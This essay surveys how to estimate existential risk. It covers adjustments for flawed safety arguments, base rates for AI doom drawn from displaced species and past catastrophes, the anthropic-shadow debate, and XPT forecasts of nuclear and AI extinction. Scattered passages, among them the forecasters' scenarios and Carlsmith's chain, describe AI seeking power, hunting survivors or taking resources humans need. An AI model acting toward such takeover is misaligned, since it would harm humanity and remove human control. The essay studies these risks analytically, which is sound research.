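Suppose scientists calculate a risk of 1 in a billion. Their argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, we think the catastrophe is very unlikely and give that a 1 in 1,000 chance too:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the scientists' figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion, or even zero, would make hardly any difference. Bethe insisted that atmospheric ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible, but on this view even that claim depends on the physics and the calculation being right.

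The adjustment matters much less for moderate probabilities. If someone calculates a risk of 10% and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the full probability must be between 9.99% and 10.09%.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. A model failed in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Its designers at Los Alamos had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. This is probably their most relevant example, because the designers were experts in a hard science who knew that lives depended on their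 being right. (At least one of the rival models of soot in a nuclear winter must also be badly wrong.)

Studies of arithmetic errors suggest that hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one analysis estimated that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

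None of these figures gives the failure rate of safety reviews in physics. Retractions include fraud as well as honest mistakes, and many errors in published papers don't affect the conclusion, but many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems a fair guess for a careful review, and 1 in a billion is not believable. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their limit. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

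In 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that the RHIC was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters destroyed most planets, everyone able to think about the question would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below 1 in a trillion a year.

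Ord and colleagues treat this as a warning, since the experts had missed a serious gap. But the corrected limit was 2,000 times lower than the 1 in 500 million a year that Dar and colleagues had calculated. This flaw turned out to be harmless, which is weak evidence that the risk is low even when the calculation is flawed.

The same method produced a more worrying result for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine CERN was about to start. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) had found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in return for the experiment. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so the total risk had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, which they considered generous, the chance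 of disaster if there was a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted specialists from outside physics to examine the question.

They were more impressed by an analysis of black holes by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, because its conclusion would be wrong only if multiple arguments all failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and matter would stop the charged ones that cosmic rays create, so the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

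### Is the risk given a flaw just a guess?

The formula's weak point is P(X given not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. In the worked example, setting it to 1 in a billion leaves the total at 1 in a billion, while setting it to 1 in 10 raises the total to 1 in 10,000. A critic can fairly complain that the formula gives whatever answer its user wants. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for the LHC.

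Physicists can also argue that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the disaster more likely. Jaffe and colleagues note that the odd assumptions needed to get around their cosmic-ray limits would not make a collider more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. They add that no limit is possible if we allow arbitrarily bad physics.

Anyone who relies on a calculated risk has to guess how large the risk would be if the calculation were wrong, even if they have never seen the formula. If an argument puts a risk at 1 in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, anyone who accepts that figure is assuming that the risk given a flaw is no more than about 1 in a million. The formula makes this assumption explicit, so others can ask them to defend it.

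Some guesses are also much better than others, and a sensible starting point is the probability we would have given the catastrophe if we had never heard the argument. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They answer that because there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to cause a catastrophe, not dropping it is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. Strangelets are different because physicists had described how one might destroy the Earth.

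Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take calculated risks at face value, the best estimate in the worked example would still be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

### Equal numbers, unequal trust

Asteroids make a good reference point because a second line of evidence limits how wrong the risk estimate could be if the first line fails. If astronomers had made a major mistake in tracking asteroids, the crater record would still show that the risk is at most about 1 in 6,000 per century. For colliders, cosmic rays provide a similar but weaker check on theory. AI has neither a record of past cases nor a well-tested theory.

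Suppose three experts each calculate a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 for this century. The inputs below are illustrative, except for the 1 in 6,000.

| Danger | Chance of a flaw | Risk given a flaw | Full probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 860,000 |
| Collider | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The asteroid figure barely changes, while the AI figure rises a thousandfold. Someone could reasonably choose lower inputs for AI, but inputs low enough to keep the total near 1 in 1,000,000 would be hard to justify. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the case against AI doom is flawed, the risk of doom if it is flawed would have to be well below 1 in 100,000. LeCun's view that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid strike, if he means one that would wipe out humanity, requires this sort of confidence.

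People do find flaws in their own arguments about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician and Fields Medalist, says that in January 2025 he relied mainly on the argument that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now counts his old arguments among the first that occur to people, and says there are well-known replies to them. Those replies may have good answers, and Gowers is still "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position. But a 1 in 10 chance of a flaw seems, if anything, low when the debate is this unsettled.

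The possibility of a flaw also counts against near-certainty of doom. Suppose someone's argument gives a p(doom) of 99%, but they accept a 1 in 10 chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 20% if it were. Their p(doom) should then be about 91%, which raises their estimate of humanity's chance of survival from 1% to about 9%.

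## Base rates for AI doom taken from other dangers

Someone who distrusts every argument about AI can still ask how often similar things have gone badly. Forecasters call this the outside view. They use the base rate in a reference class as a prior, the probability they assign before looking at the details of the case. If a fifth of a city's tunnels opened late, the prior for the next one opening late is 20%, and learning that its route crosses a fault line would raise the estimate.

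Nobody has a record of past superhuman AI systems, so the reference class must be made up of other things, such as asteroids, extinct animals or earlier inventions. The choice of class can change the prior by a factor of more than 1,000.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), made what he believed was the first attempt to collect such base rates for superhuman AGI. He looked for classes its arrival might plausibly belong to, and took several measures of extinction or serious failure from each. He weighted the measures within a class equally, unless some largely repeated each other or one seemed clearly better. He gave the most weight to the class of what happens to other species when a more capable one appears, then to other alleged threats to humanity, and far less to everything else.

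| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity | 0% | 0.056% | 0.00539% |
| AI systems so far | 0% | 0.104% | 0.0718% |
| Defective products | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.29% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Species displaced by a more capable one | 0% | 67% | 6.69% |

The figures are all conditional on superhuman AGI appearing, and they cover the first fifty years afterward. The average for displaced species is about 1,200 times the average for known threats.

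The choice of measure can matter even more than the choice of class. For defective products, the highest figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. The lowest seems to be the chance that a piece of meat is both recalled and deadly. The first is nearly 3 billion times the second, because a recall is a very loose criterion for "catastrophe" and a death from one piece of meat is a very strict one.

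Today's AI systems might look like the natural class for tomorrow's, but they turned out to be nearly useless. Freitas-Groff took the deaths in a database of AI incidents, fitted curves to them and extended the curves to 8 billion deaths. Some curves gave a yearly chance of zero and one gave about 1 in 10,000, but none passed a statistical test of how well it fitted the data. There were at most a few dozen deadly incidents to work with. (The 0.104% in the table appears to be a ten-year figure. Fifty years at the highest yearly rate would give about 0.5%.)

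Across all the classes, the ordinary weighted average was 3.75% and the geometric mean was 0.032%. Freitas-Groff concluded that reasonable ways of choosing and combining classes give priors between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for extinction from AGI by 2070.

That range includes Ord's 1 in 10, Carlsmith's 5.1% and the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, although these estimates cover different periods and outcomes. It also includes the average Metaculus forecast from March 2026, which Growiec and Prettner report as a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. So the base rates can't settle most disagreements between published estimates. But anyone well outside the range, such as someone who is nearly certain of doom, has to justify the difference.

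Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of resources now available to humans that superhuman AI would control. His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16–26%. He based them on measures such as the share of land that humans have taken from other species and the share of national income that governments spend. A large share for AI needn't be a disaster, since people might still decide what the systems do with it. He thought the probability of existential catastrophe should lie between his figures for extinction and his figures for control.

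### Known threats and displaced species

AI can be grouped with threats such as asteroids and pandemics for two reasons. First, people have made a plausible case that each of those threats could wipe out humanity, and so far the same is true of AI. Second, killing every human is very hard, whatever the cause, so estimates of the probability of extinction from other causes may at least be the right order of magnitude for AI.

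Freitas-Groff's list of threats includes nuclear war, for which he used Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of 1 in 2 million a year, or about 1 in 40,000 over fifty years. It also includes exploding stars, climate change and the collapse of empty space, the last of which he put at 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰ a year. The highest probability on the list is for bioterrorism, at 0.056% over fifty years. That estimate comes from extending a curve fitted to past attacks until it reaches 8 billion deaths.

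He wanted only estimates with some empirical basis, and this rule kept the average low. It excluded Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century for nuclear war, which is 20 times the figure he used. He hesitated over Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate but included it because they cited other research, though it may be no more empirical than Ord's.

Freitas-Groff thought base rates from the whole class were probably too low for AI. An AI system with goals might seek out survivors, which an asteroid can't do. On the other hand, scientists have studied how an asteroid could kill everyone, and the case that AI could do so is more speculative.

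The comparison with other species starts from the fear that humans could end up like the animals they displaced. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after people arrived, which gives an estimate of 50%. But humans may be an exception among intelligent animals. As far as Freitas-Groff knew, no other great ape had caused an extinction, so he also divided the 50% by the eight species of great apes, which gives 6.25%, and by about 450 species of primates, which gives 0.11%. The three estimates use the same extinctions and differ only in which animals count as a "more capable species".

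The megafauna also took thousands of years to disappear. To get a fifty-year figure, he gave equal weight to two assumptions about AI's pace. If AI worked at the pace of a biological species, the measures based on humans would drop to zero. If its pace were set by computing, AI would do as much computation in fifty years as all the humans who lived up to the time of the extinctions, and as much damage.

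The causes of past extinctions help show how far the comparison applies to AI. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt explains that most predators don't wipe out their prey. Prey evolve better defences, and when they become rare the predators starve, which lets the prey recover. Humans got around both limits. They reached places such as Australia and the Americas, where animals had not evolved alongside them, and they ate so many foods that they could wipe out one species while living on others. Losses were smallest in Africa, where large animals had lived with humans and their ancestors from the start.

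Steinhardt, an AI researcher, thinks AI resembles the dangerous newcomers because it can copy itself and people have not adapted to it. But he notes that a species that kills off another usually doesn't depend on its victim. AI that still needed people to run power stations and make chips would depend on them, much as a predator with only one kind of prey depends on that prey. The comparison with megafauna therefore fits best if AI can maintain itself without human help.

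### Inventions that have not ended the world

Many inventions might have frightened a thoughtful person at the time, but none has killed everyone. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. He then applied the Jeffreys estimate, 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless inventions.

His results depend on how he counted past inventions. Grouping similar inventions gave a probability of 5%, which corresponds to nine categories. Counting each invention separately gave 0.61%, which corresponds to 81 inventions. In a third version, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with a plausible claim of extinction risk, and assumed the same share of past inventions would have seemed threatening. This gave 6.33%.

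None of these numbers is really a frequency, because the frequency is zero. With no inventions at all, the formula gives 50%. Nine harmless categories divide that starting value by 10, and 81 harmless inventions divide it by 82. If the starting value counts for as much as one observation, as it does here, the same division applies wherever one starts:

| Starting probability | After 9 harmless categories | After 81 harmless inventions |
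|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.61% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.012% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.00012% |

Someone who starts out thinking a new invention has a 1% chance of ending humanity should therefore end up at 0.1% after looking at the same historical record. A starting value of 50% seems far too high when all we know about a technology is that someone could tell a frightening story about it. Freitas-Groff agreed that his figures were best read as upper limits, since they ignore everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

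He also calculated how high the risk per invention could be before a clean record had less than a 1% chance of occurring. For nine categories, the answer is 40%. The history of invention is strong evidence against the idea that threatening technologies usually kill everyone, but we can't use it to distinguish a risk of 5% from a risk of one in a million.

### Steinhardt's count of past catastrophes

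Disasters have killed a large part of humanity before, so a base rate for them can start from real events. Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in under a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

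Eleven of those 17 happened after 1500, which is about 0.02 a year, or two a century. Among events that large, Steinhardt found that the frequency was roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of humanity killed. An event ten times as deadly is therefore about a tenth as common. If r is written as a fraction, his numbers correspond to:

yearly rate ≈ 0.0002/r

For catastrophes that kill 10% or more of the population, the 1/r pattern gives a rate of 0.002 a year, or one event every 500 years, and about a 5% chance over 25 years. This rate is less reliable than the one for 1%, because the pattern predicts only about one such event since 1500. Historians' death tolls are also often guesses, and a different estimate for a single famine or war could change the count.

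Steinhardt didn't extend the pattern to extinction, but setting r to 1 does so and gives a rate of 0.0002 a year, which is 1% over fifty years and 2% over a century. That is about 190 times the average for known threats over the same fifty years, and about 400 times Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for nuclear war.

The extrapolation assumes that a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. This is hard to believe because epidemics slow down when they run out of people to infect, wars end when armies collapse, and the survivors of a famine have more food each. The last 1% of humanity would also include people on remote islands and in well-stocked shelters, who are much harder to kill than the first 1%.

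It also assumes that the curve keeps its shape well beyond the data, although the shape already fails for smaller disasters. For events that killed at least 0.1%, the pattern predicts 20 a century, but Steinhardt found only eight. Historians may have missed many of these events, or the true curve may be log-normal, which can look like 1/r over a short range but falls faster for the largest events. If the curve is log-normal, extinction would be much rarer than 1/r suggests.

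Finally, the extrapolation assumes a constant rate. Steinhardt's list has many more disasters between 1850 and 1950 than before, and far fewer since about 1960. He suspected that the earlier increase was mostly due to better records. He thought better food supplies had probably reduced famines for good, but that the decline in major wars might not last.

We can test this result against the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. At 0.0002 a year, we would expect 40 extinctions in that time, and the chance of surviving would be less than 1 in 10¹⁷. So the 1/r pattern can't have held all the way up to extinction for most of human history. The modern rate could still be higher than the ancient one, because trade and travel now spread diseases and wars across the world.

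Steinhardt started from a historical base rate of 5% for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he expected AI to add another 10 percentage points. Two-thirds of his total therefore comes from his views about AI, mainly that AI systems can copy themselves and might coordinate better than people do.

### Can survivors learn from having survived?

The 200,000-year test may seem unfair, since nobody could look back on the extinction of their own species. Critics of long-term forecasting sometimes say that the base rate for human extinction is zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the point but calls it only mild comfort because the past is a limited guide, and some philosophers think it should be no comfort.

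*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes a hypothetical supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in a given period and a 10% chance of leaving survivors if it does. Of 100 such planets, 50 would have no eruption, 45 would have one that killed everyone, and five would have one with survivors. Of the 55 planets with people left, only five, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past, but the true chance is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, nobody would ever find one in their past, however common eruptions were. The paper concludes that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events certain to wipe us out.

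Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out part of the evidence. If eruptions are common and deadly, few planets keep their inhabitants for long. Our survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels out the distortion.

Suppose the geological record shows one eruption in 11 periods. That record is about 72 times as likely if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 as if it is 1 in 2. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption doesn't change this ratio, because it multiplies both probabilities equally. So the survivors should estimate the chance of an eruption from the frequency they see, as they would with a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

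A well-known analogy supports the view that our existence is no evidence of how dangerous the planet is. If someone fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than that, the catch is no evidence of whether the pond has small fish. Thomas points out that this is true only if the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. If an expert designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, large holes would be evidence that there were no small ones. In the same way, our existence depends on how dangerous the planet is, so it is some evidence of the danger.

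Thomas also imagines a Martian whose own planet is safe and who studies Earth. She could have seen humanity die out, so nobody would object if she took its long survival as a sign of low risk. A human who knows the same facts has no good reason to reach a different conclusion.

This seems right, though Thomas expects disagreement over the step about how to reason when a chance event affects how many people will ever exist. If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom were wrong to think that physicists couldn't use the Earth's survival as evidence when they assessed the risk from colliders, and the 200,000-year test is also valid. Surviving that long is a million times more likely if the yearly extinction rate is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000.

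The record is still not very informative about AI. Asteroids and volcanoes threatened people throughout those 200,000 years, nuclear weapons for about 80 of them, and superhuman AI for none. Freitas-Groff noted that observer selection has little effect on the recent man-made dangers on his list. The record for those dangers is weak mainly because it is short.

### Does AI belong to any class?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for base rates is hopeless. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares predictions by how closely past events resemble the new one. Coin tosses are almost identical. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it includes, which is accurate enough to set a price. Greece's feared exit from the euro in 2015 was harder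 to classify. Tetlock suggested that it could be treated as a failed negotiation, a country leaving an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

They think extinction from AI resembles past events far less than even a Greek exit does. They considered animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and said that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Growiec and Prettner agree that there are no precedents "or even close analogies", and call experts' figures guesstimates. They ask instead how high a risk of doom society should accept in return for faster economic growth.

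Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often larger ones should happen and how much dust they would raise. Steinhardt's curve also extends from smaller events to larger ones, but no physical law requires both a famine and an extinction to lie on it.

They don't think a forecaster's good record can make up for the lack of a reference class. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet by the usual scoring methods, it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to show reliably which was better. A superforecaster's record on elections and wars therefore can't show whether they can estimate tiny risks accurately.

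This is a strong argument against treating any one figure as a measurement, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say the reference classes are uninformative. The extinction of the megafauna is some evidence of how a far more capable newcomer treats others it has no concern for, though not of whether people can build AI that cares about them. In a chain like Carlsmith's, the species class could inform the later steps, from AI seeking power to humanity losing it, but the earlier steps would need other evidence.

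A reader of their essay raised a different problem, which applies to every comparison with a natural disaster. For AI, "the risk if we do nothing" is hard to define. People can estimate the risk from asteroids without considering human action, then ask how much a defence system would reduce it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions.

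Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments using these probabilities to justify restrictions on AI development, and they think the burden of proof falls on those who want the restrictions. Another reader answered that uncertainty can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, but it's hard to see how anyone could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

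### "Reference class tennis"

Other critics accept that AI belongs to some reference classes but object that it belongs to too many. In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the general problem that an event can belong to many reference classes, each of which may give it a different probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because probabilities are predictions people make with models, and an event doesn't have one true probability. We can still check such predictions by calibration, which means seeing whether things given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, but nobody can do this for human extinction.

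Without a check, people can choose the class that gives the answer they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), called this "reference class tennis" and gave three rival classes for AI that improves itself:

- One forum user put it with prophecies of a new world, which supposedly had never come true.
- The economist Robin Hanson put it with the beginnings of farming and industry, after which growth sped up, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two.
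- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look foolish.

Whichever of them turned out to be right could say afterwards that AI had obviously belonged to their class all along.

Yudkowsky complained mainly that people use the phrase "outside view" to end discussions. He accepted that base rates work well for predicting when students will finish their homework. In one study, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, finished one day before it, and said that this was what usually happened. A new student's reasons for expecting to do better deserve little weight, because researchers have seen many similar students give similar reasons and still finish later than they expected. He compared predicting the new student's finish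 to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. There are no earlier draws for self-improving AI, so the homework studies give no reason to stop listening to arguments about it.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had, and that calling a type of argument weak doesn't end a conversation. He thought the main issue was how well tested each side's concepts were, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky answered that people often choose a conclusion, look for a reference class that supports it, and present the result as the neutral outside view.

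Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that the lack of any precedent for AGI is a reason to trust base rates less, since they would be most useful if we had already seen many AGI systems arrive. He calls it exactly backwards to say that the lack of precedent forces us to rely on the outside view.

Freitas-Groff took these objections seriously but didn't think they made his base rates useless. He offered the rates as a starting point and encouraged people to adjust them in light of arguments about AI. Some reference classes are more plausible than others, and even a wide spread of results can show which estimates are reasonable and which class a high or low estimate relies on. In his results, the more someone trusts the comparison with humans' effect on other animals, the more worried about AI they should be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that even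 when nobody can estimate the probability of extinction precisely, researchers can ask which assumptions matter and what evidence would change their assessment.

Bayes factors measure how strong the other evidence must be to move someone from a base rate to a given p(doom). To reach 50% from the displaced-species average of 6.69%, someone needs evidence that is about 14 times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that isn't. From the known-threats average, they need evidence about 18,600 times as likely. To reach 0.01%, someone who starts from known threats needs little evidence, but someone who starts from displaced species needs evidence about 700 times as likely in a world that isn't heading for doom as in one that is.

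## Forecasting tournaments that asked about both risks

Most estimates of nuclear risk and AI risk come from different people using different definitions, which makes them hard to compare. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked the same people about both risks, using the same thresholds and dates.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its origins in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, began planning it in 2021, soon after Ord published *The Precipice*. People were widely quoting Ord's table of risks, but its estimates came from one philosopher, and Karger and Tetlock couldn't find a systematic survey to compare it with. They spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from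 annoyance to extinction.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included about 30 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists. They worked through four stages:

1. Everyone gave forecasts privately.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
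4. Each team saw another team's forecasts and could revise its own.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and their teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful. The winners got cash prizes.

Paying people for accuracy is harder when the answer won't be known until 2100. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what other superforecasters and experts will say and are scored on how close they get. The hope is that someone who can predict what careful people will conclude is probably reasoning well. But the method also rewards familiarity with one's own group. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together.

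The discussions ran to more than five million words, and their quality was uneven. Karger remembers an expert citing Ord's book and a superforecaster replying that this was only one philosopher's opinion, after which the two made no further progress. One participant complained that some people had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought that 59 questions were too many for participants to argue each one in enough depth.

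### Why the order reverses

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows for nuclear weapons and AI, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
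| Extinction from natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but less likely to kill everyone. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure shows how this can happen. Their medians imply that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. (These are only rough guides, because a ratio of two medians need not match the ratio any one person had in mind.)

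The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters expected some people to survive a nuclear war. Most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would bother to bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Forecasters similarly argued that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of hunting down isolated tribes. But they also imagined ways an AI could cause extinction without looking for anyone, such as using up resources that humans need or cooling the planet for its own purposes. An AI might also deliberately keep killing people after the first billion deaths, whereas the countries fighting a nuclear war would run out of warheads.

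Among the experts there was no reversal by 2100, since the AI specialists' 12% for catastrophe was already higher than the nuclear specialists' 8%.

The order also depends on the date:

| Extinction by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
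| AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear extinction by 2030 was ten times as likely as AI extinction. They thought AI extinction was more likely only for the later dates, by a factor of three for 2050 and five for 2100, because the danger from AI depended on machines nobody had yet built.

### A steady ratio between very different estimates

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. For extinction caused by nuclear weapons, the nuclear experts' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters'. The AI estimate was roughly five times the nuclear estimate among both experts and superforecasters. This could suggest that people agree on how the two risks compare even when they disagree about how large each one is.

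The experts' ratio is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its two figures come from different groups. Specialists may worry more about their own subject, partly because people who think a danger is negligible rarely spend a career on it. The 44 experts from outside the nuclear field gave a median of 0.19% for nuclear extinction, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure. If the AI experts had similar views on nuclear war, their ratio of AI to nuclear risk would be about 16. There were also only 13 nuclear experts, so replacing two or three of them could have changed the median noticeably.

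Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is higher still, at 100, compared with five for the superforecasters. They were closer on nuclear war and natural risks. Ord put nuclear war at ten times all natural risks together, and the superforecasters put it at 17 times. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agreed on the ratios between risks, but this is true only of nuclear and natural risks.

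Karger found that people who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for others. He suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. If so, part of the disagreement over AI is really about the world's fragility in general, and asking for people's nuclear estimates as well is an easy way to find out how much. For example, a p(doom) of 5% means something different from a person who gives nuclear extinction 2% than from a person who gives it 0.01%.

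The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about some risks, but the two groups gave almost identical answers for natural causes such as asteroids. Both could start from the same geological and astronomical records, and neither needed a theory about how governments or machines would behave.

### Where the nuclear estimates came from

Some forecasters apparently excluded Hiroshima and Nagasaki from their base rate for nuclear war because they considered the Second World War too exceptional, which left them with a rate of zero.

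Other forecasters counted near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and gave each one a probability of ending in nuclear war. This uses more of the historical record, but the answer depends heavily on the probabilities chosen. With ten near misses, the chance of at least one nuclear war would have been 18% if each had a 2% chance of causing one, and 65% if each had a 10% chance. Forecasters also had to decide which incidents counted as near misses, and governments may have kept some secret. One team noticed that people with higher forecasts gave more weight to the near misses and to the failings of the leaders involved.

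Forecasters also disagreed about whether 2022 was unusually dangerous. Some pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to tension between the US and China. Others thought this view reflected recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to recent events.

The forecasters disagreed even more about nuclear winter. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. Forecasters noted that many researchers who predict severe effects have campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the campaigning had influenced the science or the other way round.

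The forecasts for 2030 make it possible to see roughly where the superforecasters and nuclear experts parted ways:

| Outcome by 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.02% | 20 |

The two groups nearly agreed about whether someone would use a nuclear weapon but disagreed more and more about what would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute also suspects that they differed more over nuclear winter than over the chance of war. Only four nuclear experts answered the first question, so the 4.5% could easily be wrong. But the pattern fits the science, which is weakest on the step from famine to extinction.

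### Eleven orders of magnitude

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. More than a tenth of them put it below 1 in 5 million. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The superforecasters' nuclear estimates clustered more closely around 1 in 1,000, although one person gave 1 in a trillion.

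As in the Carnegie workshops, the forecasters who gave the smallest estimates may all have just meant "no". The disagreement between 0.1% and 20% matters much more, because what governments should do depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

The spread also makes the choice of average important. A median doesn't depend on how high the answers in the top half are. If five of the 88 superforecasters who answered had said 20%, they would have brought the mean above 1%, while the median stayed at 0.38%. Karger and his colleagues had good reason to use medians, since a few careless answers can't distort them. But if each forecaster is equally likely to be right, 0.38% is too low a summary of their views, for the same reason as with the two nuclear chains.

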